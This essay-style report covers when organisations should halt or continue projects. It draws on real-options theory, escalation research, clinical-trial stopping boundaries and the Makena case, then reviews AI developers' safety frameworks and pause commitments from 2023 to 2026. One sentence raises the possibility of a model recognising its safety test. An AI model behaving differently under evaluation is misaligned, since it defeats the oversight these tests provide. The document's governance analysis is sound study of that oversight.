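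This matters because the value of an option depends on somebody being willing to give it up. Suppose a trial costs 10 and is equally likely to lead to a good project, which gains 100, or a bad one, which loses 80 if the company continues. If the company always drops bad projects, the trial is worth

0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40.

If it never drops them, the trial is worth nothing:

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 − 10 = 0.

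If the bad project would lose 200, the trial is worth running only when the company would drop the project at least 60% of the time. So "keeping our options open" is a reason to continue only if the company could actually stop.

Adner and Levinthal recommend deciding in advance which markets and methods a project may try, and by when. They accept that this can waste discoveries, because a project that fails at its original aim may reveal a better one. They also doubt that a whole company can commit to such limits, since it may later have good reason to break them. A company can impose limits on its teams more easily.

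McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow replied in the same journal with *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*. Their main objection is that exit criteria written at the start contain only what people knew then. They imagine a company that sends a ship up an unmapped river to look for gold. The crew finds gold closer to the coast than anyone expected, so the company builds a railway and a bridge instead of relying on boats. A rigid plan might have treated that change as a failure.

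They also argue that flexibility includes changing a project's size or purpose, as well as ending it. In their view, undisciplined management explains the great corporate failures better than options theory does. Their list of things that help organisations stop includes fixed criteria, but also publicly stating a spending limit, replacing the managers, making costs visible, and assigning different people to start and evaluate a project.

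McGrath advised a team that had intended to make a large, irreversible investment in services based on Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology, and helped it redesign the plan as a series of small trials. The company later folded the project into an existing business and closed the separate venture, which was easier because it had spent less. One success reported by the team's own adviser is limited evidence, but it shows that a team can stop without having fixed every criterion in advance.

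The two papers also disagree about whether real options suit Knightian uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. Adner and Levinthal think the method suits risks with known odds, while McGrath and colleagues think it appeals partly because it can be used when the odds are unknown. For an AI developer, the answer may depend on which part of a project is uncertain. A model that fails as a tutor might succeed as a coding assistant, so its commercial aim can reasonably change. But if a model has shown signs that it could help someone make a weapon, finding new customers doesn't make it safe. A committee could let the commercial aim change while keeping the limits on harm fixed.

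### When flexibility is worth less than commitment

McGrath and colleagues rely on managers to learn as they go, but managers can do this only if they can interpret the results. Posen, Leiblein and Chen (2018), in *Toward a behavioral theory of real options*, examine what happens when they can't. Standard options theory covers uncertainty about a project's future value. Posen and colleagues add uncertainty about its current value and biases in how people learn from feedback. In their computer model, more uncertainty can make flexibility less valuable, and a company that commits to one path can do better than one that stays flexible.

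A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a project is equally likely to gain 100 or lose 60. A company that commits to it expects to gain 20. Another company can drop the project after a year, and does so whenever the evidence looks bad. If it reads the evidence correctly with probability *a*, it expects

0.5 × *a* × 100 − 0.5 × (1 − *a*) × 60 = 80*a* − 30.

The company that acts on the evidence expects 50 if the evidence is perfect and 42 if it is 90% accurate. At 55% accuracy the company expects only 14, less than the company that never looked, because it often drops good projects and keeps bad ones. The two companies do equally well at 62.5% accuracy.

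A company that knew how weak its evidence was could ignore it and do no worse than if it had simply committed. Unless staying flexible costs money, noisy evidence therefore does harm here only when the company trusts it too much, which fits Posen and colleagues' emphasis on biased learning.

A developer may do better to commit to not starting. If the bad outcome meant a loss of 140 instead of 60, a developer that always went ahead would lose 20 on average. One that relied on evidence with 55% accuracy would lose 4 on average, and one that never started would lose nothing. Weak safety tests could therefore undermine a plan to "continue and see" even if the developer honestly intends to stop when the results are bad.

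### Commitments at an AI developer

Anthropic's finances illustrate the structural forces that an AI developer may face. Its securities filing of November 2, 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, as Fortune (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. The company would take about 13 years to bring in $895 billion at that level, but less than two years if revenue kept growing at that quarter's rate of 47%.

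A halt that stopped this growth would make the commitments much harder to meet. How much money a halt would save depends on the contracts. Money that Anthropic must pay whether or not it trains another model is close to a sunk cost. If it can cancel a contract for a fee, only the fee is unavoidable. During a pause in pretraining, it might also use the same computers to serve customers or study safety.

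The company also depends on its customers. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter despite the $17 billion in revenue. If it paused pretraining, it could keep selling its existing models for a time, but withdrawing them would end that income at once. Withdrawal would therefore be the most expensive way to stop, though it would also protect people most if the danger lay in a model already in use.

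Developers have also changed their safety rules shortly before the rules would apply. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its policy so that the security standard for that model no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A developer might make such a change to correct an impractical rule or to avoid a delay, and the timing doesn't show which.

Financial commitments don't rule out restraint, either. Anthropic announced its six-week delay to pretraining four weeks after the November filing. Three months before the filing, it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk after incidents in cybersecurity tests, instead of treating each incident as normal. But six weeks is short compared with a halt, and one delay is little evidence of what the company would do if stopping threatened its survival. Contracts and sales figures also don't show why its leaders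 continue. They may believe that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Telling reasons from rationalisations

Outsiders can rarely establish a committee's motives, so it is more useful to test the reasons the committee gives. Three questions help, and the committee can answer them from its own records.

A committee can set aside past spending by asking, "Would we start this programme today?" But if restarting is expensive, as in the earlier example of hysteresis, the committee may be right to continue a programme it would not start from scratch. A fairer question is whether a new owner, who received the programme at its present stage and had no reputation to defend, would keep it running. If the answer is no, a committee that continues should be able to name the loss from stopping that justifies its decision.

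The committee should ask what result would have stopped the programme. The answer is most useful if somebody wrote it down before the results arrived. If no member can name such a result, the reviews are not affecting the decision. The committee should also ask how likely a harmful programme would be to produce that result. If only one harmful programme in 20 would, the condition will let the other 19 continue.

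*Did the standard move after the result?* A committee can have a good reason to change a test, for instance because every new model passes it. It should then ask whether it would have looked for the same fault if the programme had done well. Suppose it uses the earlier test, which 60% of harmful programmes and 40% of acceptable ones fail. If it repeats the test after every failure and accepts a pass the second time, it catches only 36% of harmful programmes instead of 60%, assuming the tests are independent. False alarms also fall, from 40% to 16%, so a committee might reasonably choose this rule in advance. If it decides on the second test only after seeing the first result, it may not notice that it has weakened its standard.

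Someone who did not start the programme should ask these questions. The bank study supports this, as does the earlier attempt to apply Staw and Ross's advice in a working organisation, though only conditionally. Adner and Levinthal suggest a further check on the company as a whole. If it really treats its projects as options, it should abandon more of them than other companies do, and abandon them sooner.

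### A halt that outlasted its review date

Inertia can keep a halt in place too. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission, the body through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. It also required itself to assess the effects of that decision by 1990 and to consider setting other limits. The limits are still zero more than 30 years after that deadline.

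The voting rule explains much of this. Changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes, so the zero limits stay in place as long as slightly more than a quarter of voting members want them. The same threshold had made those limits harder to adopt in 1982.

The conditions for restarting also grew. The commission's scientists developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches, and in 1993 the chair of its Scientific Committee resigned in protest at the delay in adopting it. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but did not use it, because members also wanted an inspection system and could not agree on one. They had serious reason to want one, because evidence was emerging that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch records for decades. Some governments also opposed commercial whaling however many whales there were, so no scientific result would have satisfied them.

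A halt to AI development could last in the same way. Opponents can always ask for one more study before development resumes, because no number of safe trials proves that a catastrophe is impossible. The people who would have benefited may not know what they have lost, so they may put little pressure on the committee. The committee should ask the same questions about a halt, including whether it would impose one today, what result would end it, and whether the conditions for restarting changed after developers met them.

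## Rules set in advance and what makes them hold

A committee that writes down in advance what result would stop a programme, or end a halt, can later check whether it has changed its standard. A precommitment also restricts what the committee may do once the result arrives.

### Why a committee would bind itself

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used Ulysses as the model of someone who can predict that he will later want the wrong thing and removes the choice in advance.

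Binding oneself in advance can also help someone whose aims never change, as the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once the houses exist, though, protecting them becomes the best policy by the government's own standards. People foresee this and build the houses anyway. The plan was best when the government made it, but it was not time-consistent. A law against building the dams would have kept the houses away.

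Both problems could arise with AI. A developer's committee would resemble Ulysses if it promised in January to withhold a risky model and by April badly wanted the revenue. A regulator would resemble the government in the flood-plain example if it threatened to withdraw any model that proved harmful. Once hospitals depended on a model, withdrawing it might do more damage than leaving it in use, so the threat, unlike an adaptive speed limit, is not time-consistent. A developer that expected the regulator to back down would have a reason to make hospitals depend on its model quickly.

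Elster later qualified the comparison with Ulysses, arguing in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others. A company's safety rule may also bind others if the directors who adopted it have left. Their successors may see it as somebody else's promise, so the rule needs more support than the consciences of those who adopted it.

### What a fixed rule gives up

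A committee that binds itself to a rule in advance loses the ability to act on information it did not foresee, even when that information shows that following the rule has become dangerous.

Suppose a rule calls for a stop ten times over the years. In eight cases stopping is right. In the other two, something unforeseen, such as a fault in the test, makes it a mistake. A needless stop is a loss of 1, and wrongly continuing is a loss of 3. A committee that always obeys the rule loses 2 in total. A committee that judges each case for itself avoids those two mistakes, but it may also talk itself into continuing when it should stop. If it does so in a share *r* of the eight cases, it loses

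8 × *r* × 3 = 24*r*.

Judgment is therefore better only if *r* is below about 8%. If half of the ten stops were mistakes, the rigid committee would lose 5 and the committee using judgment would lose 15*r*, so judgment would be better if *r* was below a third. This suggests that a rule based on a new, unproven test should be easier to override than one based on a test with a long record.

### The five parts of a precommitment

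The developer in the first section promised in January not to release its model if the model failed a test in April. That promise leaves a lot open:

| Part | What it settles | January promise | A fuller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What result activates the rule | The model fails the test | 10 or more serious failures in 100 trials |
| Default | What happens if the result is unclear | Not stated | No release with 2 to 9 failures |
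| Deadline | When the evidence has to be in | April | April 30, with an unfinished test treated as unclear |
| Decider | Who applies the rule | The committee | An outside panel |
| Price of override | What it takes to break the rule | Nothing | The panel's consent and a published reason |

Leaving out one part of a rule can make the other parts ineffective. The whaling commission set a deadline for reviewing its zero catch limits but did not specify what would happen if its members disagreed, so the limits stayed.

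A barrier to overriding a rule works best when it mainly deters overrides made for bad reasons. A fine is the same whether the committee has found a real fault in the test or simply wants the revenue. A requirement to convince an outside panel is much easier to meet if the committee can document the fault.

### One result under two defaults

When evidence is ambiguous, the default usually decides what happens. Suppose a committee considers a model unacceptable if it fails seriously in more than 5% of uses, and tests it in 100 trials. If the true failure rate were exactly 5%, the chance of ten or more failures would be less than 5%, and so would the chance of one or none. The committee therefore treats ten or more failures as showing danger and one or none as ruling it out. Two to nine failures are inconclusive.

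Suppose two committees use the same test and the same standard of proof, and both see the model fail five times. The committee whose rule is "stop if danger is shown" continues, while the one whose rule is "stop unless danger is ruled out" stops.

Such results would be common:

| True failure rate | Danger ruled out | Inconclusive | Danger shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (acceptable) | 19% | 80% | Under 1% |
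| 8% (unacceptable) | Under 1% | 72% | 28% |

The first committee would let about 72% of the unacceptable models continue, and the second would stop about 80% of the acceptable ones. Changing the trigger from nine failures to ten would matter much less than switching the default.

With 1,000 trials instead of 100, the default would decide the outcome in only about 6% of cases when the model is acceptable and 2% when it is unacceptable. But if the model could recognise the test, the default would matter just as much after 1,000 trials as after 100.

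### Experiments on remedies

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of making people more responsive to evidence about a losing project. Setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project missed them, was among the most effective, as was making failure less threatening to the decision-maker. Judging people on how they decided rather than on how the project turned out also seemed to help. Researchers later repeated that last test twice, first with materials as close as possible to the originals and then with a stronger version and more participants, and found no effect either time. Neither replication tested minimum targets.

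Who sets the target also matters. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, tested five remedies on senior executives who had to decide whether to drop a failing new product. Neither better information nor rules the executives wrote for themselves at the launch did much to reduce their bias towards continuing. Committing in advance to a ready-made rule worked much better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better still, but no remedy removed the bias completely. In the earlier marketing experiments too, the standards that helped came from someone else.

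Even a ready-made rule can backfire by making people more likely to continue a project that misses its target. In Liang's *The goal is attainable* (2021), business students decided whether to continue a new car part that had won 23.75% of its market after two years. Of the students told that its share must be at least 25%, 72.6% continued it, compared with 50.8% of those given no minimum. The effect was clearest among students who had taken over the product from someone else, 68.8% of whom continued with the rule and 35.5% without it. In a second version, the rule was to end the project if its share fell below 10%. The share was 9.5%, and 60% of the students given the rule still continued.

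Liang suggests that a near miss makes a target seem within reach. The students may also have reasonably taken the minimum as a sign that a share of about 25% was respectable. The experiment shows that people who apply a rule themselves, and face no penalty for breaking it, may treat it as a goal. Every student with a rule saw a near miss, so the experiment didn't test how they would have responded to a result far below the minimum.

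Another remedy is to plan to think, without fixing the answer. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, tested this in three experiments:

- Eighty-three people played an executive who had invested €10 million in one of a company's two divisions and then had €8 million more to divide. Some had first written down a plan to deliberate thoroughly if the situation looked unfavourable. After bad news, they put less into their original choice than the other groups did. But the effect of the plan did not differ reliably between good and bad news, so it may just have made people less attached to their first choice.
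- Sixty-three students played a form of poker for real money, in which each new card cost twice as much as the last. Those who planned to deliberate matched their bets more closely to the odds than those who planned to decide quickly.
- A third experiment, with 102 participants, repeated the game and added a group with no plan. That group's results fell between the other two, and did not differ reliably from those of the group that planned to be quick.

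The poker results are good evidence that deliberation is better than haste, but they don't establish that planning to deliberate is better than having no plan.

Doerflinger and colleagues also describe an experiment by Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen that bears on the drawbacks of a rigid rule. Some participants planned to switch strategy if they got disappointing feedback on a test, and they switched even when their latest answers had been improving. Others planned to think about how their strategy was going, and they switched only if their results were also getting worse. The second plan used more information, but it would also give a committee that wanted to continue more room to find a reason to do so.

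### When reviews feed escalation

Many companies try to limit their losses by dividing a project into stages and holding a review, or "gate", before each one. Klingebiel and Esser (2020), in *Stage-Gate Escalation*, studied how this worked at Sony Ericsson, a former mobile phone maker. In the early stages, so much was uncertain that reviewers could hardly disprove a project's business case. Later they could have, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the project and updated the business case less. When somebody did revise it downwards, the extra attention this attracted seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same three patterns in data from a second company.

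Both companies used staged reviews, so the evidence does not show that they would have done better without reviews. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021), a different study of product development, found that firms that drop projects along the way tend to make their decisions in sequence, employ dedicated portfolio managers, and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. The reward may matter more than the sequence, although a comparison between firms cannot prove this. An AI committee that meets every quarter already makes its decisions in sequence, but its members would also need some reason to want to find a problem.

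### How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical researchers have faced most of these difficulties, because a trial that runs too long may harm its patients and one that ends too soon may produce misleading results. Their usual solution is an independent monitoring board. According to course notes from SISCER, a summer programme in medical statistics at the University of Washington, a board has three to nine outside experts and typically meets once or twice a year. The board sees how each group of patients is doing during the trial, while the researchers treating those patients generally do not.

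Testing the data repeatedly during a trial raises the chance of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level will wrongly show an effect 5% of the time. A board that ran the same test at five evenly spaced points, and stopped at the first positive result, would be wrong about 14% of the time.

In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that keep the total at 5%. At each look, the board divides the difference between the two groups by its standard error to get *Z*, and stops if *Z* passes the boundary for that look. With five looks, the boundary at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*). The last column of the table shows these boundaries for an imaginary trial of 1,000 patients, half of them on the drug, in which about half of all patients recover.

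| Look | Patients so far | Boundary for *Z* | Chance of a difference this large at that look if the drug does nothing | Gap in recovery rates needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4.56 | 0.0005% | 32 points |
| 2 | 400 | 3.23 | 0.12% | 16 points |
| 3 | 600 | 2.63 | 0.9% | 11 points |
| 4 | 800 | 2.28 | 2.3% | 8 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.04 | 4.1% | 6 points |

Early on, only a very large difference justifies stopping, because results from small samples fluctuate widely. The boundary then falls, and by the final test it is only slightly higher than in an ordinary test. The boundary is constant when measured on the running total of evidence instead of on *Z*, as it is in Wald's test. The main difference from Wald's test is that the trial ends at the fifth look, whatever the evidence shows.

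The default is to continue while results stay between the boundaries. *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial*, which compares antibiotics with a placebo in premature babies, has two interim analyses. At the first, the board may recommend stopping if either group has far more bad outcomes, defined as a *Z* beyond about ±3.66. Continuing by default is easier to defend here than it would be for an AI programme, because nobody knows in advance which group is better off and the number of babies is limited.

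Boards may also stop a trial that has little chance of giving a positive answer. They can judge this by its conditional power, the probability that the finished trial would find an effect, given the data so far and an assumption about the remaining patients. Suppose researchers designed the imaginary trial in the hope of a 10-point gain in recovery, but after 600 patients the drug is only 2 points ahead. To reach the 6-point gap needed at the end, the last 400 patients would have to show a gap of about 13 points. The chance of that is about 27% if the drug's true gain is 10 points, and about 1% if it is the 2 points seen so far. A board whose rule was to stop when conditional power fell below 10% would continue on the first assumption and stop on the second, so the rule has to specify the assumption as well as the threshold.

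### Why boards may override their boundaries

Most boards treat the boundaries as guidelines, because a trial can produce important results that the rule doesn't cover. *Data Monitoring for the Aspirin Component of the Physicians' Health Study*, by DeMets and Hennekens, describes a trial of 22,071 American male doctors. One of its main aims was to learn whether aspirin reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease. In December 1987, the board unanimously recommended ending the aspirin part early, chiefly because the doctors on aspirin were having far fewer first heart attacks, which was a secondary measure. If the board had considered only deaths, half of the doctors would have kept taking a placebo.

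Researchers can also justify stopping a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they would need to stop it for benefit. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, one of SISCER's case studies, tested drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Doctors already prescribed such drugs widely because they assumed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer deaths. The drugs did suppress irregular beats, but in 1989 the researchers stopped two of them early, when 7.7% of the patients taking them had died, compared with 3.0% on placebo.

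Researchers can override a boundary, but doing so is conspicuous. In many trials the board only advises. In *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, for instance, a steering group makes the final decision. A group that ignored its board would have to defend that choice once the results were public. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, asks researchers to explain their interim analyses and stopping guidelines, but compliance with such standards is uneven. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* warns that published reports often omit crucial information about what researchers measured and whether they chose it in advance.

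### Makena and the wrong default

The United States also has a much weaker system for stopping the sale of some drugs already on the market. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions, based on early evidence that they are reasonably likely to help. The manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in a further trial.

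The FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in February 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women were published in 2019. About 11% of the women gave birth before 35 weeks whether they took the drug or a placebo, and the babies did no better with the drug. In 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval. The manufacturer objected, and a public hearing followed in October 2022. Approval ended in April 2023, four years after the trial failed.

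Makena had a trigger and a decider, but the default was to leave the drug on the market. Early approval had made its trial harder to run, because American women who could get Makena from their doctors had little reason to risk a placebo. Most participants therefore came from other countries. When the trial failed, the manufacturer argued that the women enrolled were at lower risk than the American patients who needed the drug. That argument made the failed trial ambiguous evidence, and doctors could prescribe Makena for as long as the dispute lasted.

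Makena would have left the market sooner if its approval had expired automatically without a successful trial. But automatic expiry would also remove useful drugs whose trials ran late, and some patients with serious illnesses have no alternative. Congress chose a middle course in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and manufacturers must report on progress about every six months. The withdrawal procedure is also faster, but a drug still stays on sale until the FDA acts.

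### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could copy several features of trial monitoring. It could appoint an outside board, set the boundaries before testing starts, and publish both. It could require much stronger evidence to declare a model safe than to stop it, much as a trial board may act sooner on signs of harm. The board could still override the boundaries if it gave its reasons publicly. The experiments on executives and students particularly support using an outside board, since rules that people write and apply for themselves seem to be the weakest.

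A trial board's access to the evidence is harder to copy, because the board sees the results before the sponsor does, whereas an AI developer sees its own test results first. A board overseeing an AI developer would need a right to the raw results, and preferably its own staff to run some of the tests.

AI also has no control group. A board can compare patients on a drug with similar patients on a placebo, but nobody can observe a second world in which a developer did not train its model. Researchers can compare schools or companies that use a model with others that don't in small experiments, but a catastrophe that affected everyone would leave no group for comparison.

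The outcomes are also harder to count. O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries need a stream of similar events, such as recoveries or deaths, and a treatment that stays the same throughout. Ordinary failures of a single AI model may fit this description, but rare disasters do not, and a new model can replace the old one between two reviews of the data. Even in medicine, *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* notes that trials large enough to detect a benefit are often too small to detect important differences in side effects.

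Finally, the law sets the default when an ordinary clinical trial is inconclusive. A new drug generally can't be sold in the United States until its manufacturer shows that it works, so an inconclusive trial keeps the drug off the market. An AI developer in the United States needs no such approval to release a model. If its tests are inconclusive, it can still sell the model, much as Makena stayed on sale, unless it has promised a different default and keeps the promise.

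## What AI developers promised and did, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI developer to publish a commitment on when it would hold back a model for safety reasons, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had published nine versions by July 2026, which makes the policy the best-documented precommitment by an AI developer. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks.

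### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model became capable enough to be dangerous, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't put the next set in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still promised that the company would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards.

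The default was the strongest of the five parts of Anthropic's precommitment, because it required the company to stop unless it was ready. The triggers were weaker, because Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined. It had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below, but dropped that promise in March 2025, calling it unnecessarily complex.

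Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version broadened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

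In 2024, Anthropic also changed how it tested its models. It had promised to test them every three months, and disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict. Instead, it had to make the case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This put the burden of proof on Anthropic, but let it choose the evidence after seeing the model.

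### Safeguards without proof of danger

The policy had its clearest effect in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's tests had not established that the model could seriously help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, but the company added the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

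Anthropic treated ambiguous evidence as a reason for caution, as its policy intended. This was a fairly easy test of the policy because Anthropic still released the model. It later wrote that it had been able to meet the ASL-3 standard alone and at reasonable cost. The episode shows that a company can spend money on safeguards because of a promise, but not that it would give up a model for the same reason.

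Safeguards also need checking after the release. The 11-month gap described earlier left contractors' chats without the filters against biological weapons.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of one of its entry-level AI researchers. It added that ruling out that ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like.

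Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. It gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold. In biology, its models were instead in the "zone of ambiguity", and its trial in a working laboratory did not settle the question before stronger models arrived. Anthropic could still add safeguards as a precaution, but it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Its own uncertainty made for a weak case.
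- **Politics.** Governments had become more interested in economic growth and competition over AI, and the US federal government had made little progress on safety.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

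Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For AI that can greatly accelerate research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans at that level include security research, detailed records of its AI development and closer study of its models' behaviour, but not stopping development.

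Two kinds of document replaced the pause commitment. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. One goal was for Anthropic to become at least as good at finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. The goal had a deadline and a measurable standard, but Anthropic set both and judged the result.

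The other documents are the Risk Reports, which must each assess the overall risk and explain why the benefits justify continuing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge its conclusions. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can also ask for a review.

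### What would make Anthropic stop now

The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as this version is titled, the company promises to delay development in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
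- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

If the evidence about competitors is ambiguous, neither promise applies and Anthropic may continue. Under the original policy, doubt about whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate was a reason to stop.

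Neither situation looks likely soon. Amodei wrote in his November essay that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a secure lead would be hard to find. The other promise no longer applies if even one competitor is careless.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has also stated that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances to make its models safer. This adds little as a precommitment, because a company can stop its own work without a policy.

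Anthropic has also revised the definition of "highly capable" twice since February. The basic test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April, the company clarified that this meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it, they would have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold would not have been crossed.

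Anthropic had a reason for this change, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. However, version 3.4 took effect a week before July 15, and METR, in its review of the August Risk Report, thought the models from that date had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

### A broken promise or a more honest policy

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The timing supports this criticism, because Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the safeguards might have been impossible to provide and the promise might have forced it to stop. As in the flood-plain example, the promise was not time-consistent.

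Anthropic argues in its defence that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research.

A simple example shows what this argument depends on. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 7.8%. The other outcomes depend on how its absence affects the remaining four:

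| Effect on the other four developers | Risk from each | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| They become less careful | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| No effect | 2% | 7.8% |
| They feel less pressure to hurry | 1.5% | 5.9% |

One developer's pause achieves nothing if the other developers become a quarter more dangerous, but if they slow down, it achieves much more than removing that one developer's risk.

Amodei believes that Anthropic makes its competitors more careful. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He also accepts that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that Anthropic is encouraging a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safer, and that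 the second does not justify the first if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic does more to make its competitors careful or to speed them up.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more positively. They consider three choices open to Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to claim that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise and explained why, which they think was best.

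They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause. Removing that penalty might make its reports more honest.

They defend the change but concede much of the criticism. It worried them less than it worried others partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, the promise had offered less protection than it seemed to. They accept that dropping the promise makes the release of a dangerously risky model more likely, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open.

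Williams and Freund also suggest promises Anthropic could have made without waiting for its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing especially capable models. The danger of falling behind may explain why Anthropic wouldn't promise to stop alone, but not why two of its own staff should usually have the final say. Under the current policy, the board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to continue.

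### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two danger levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. This is a firmer promise to stop than any in Anthropic's current policy.

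However, the trigger can be slow. One sign that a model has reached "Critical" for self-improvement is that AI produces new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. If OpenAI waited for three months of this evidence, it would already have made about 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The framework also has an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than people, but OpenAI might find that harder to establish.

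In July 2025, OpenAI also applied its "High" biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, without definitive evidence that the system had reached that level. OpenAI still released the system, as Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in February and September 2025, uses tests intended to warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The company then prepares a response, which may include pausing deployment or development. Because a pause is optional, the company can continue development while it works on safeguards. Before releasing a model that has reached a dangerous level, it reviews the argument that the release is safe.

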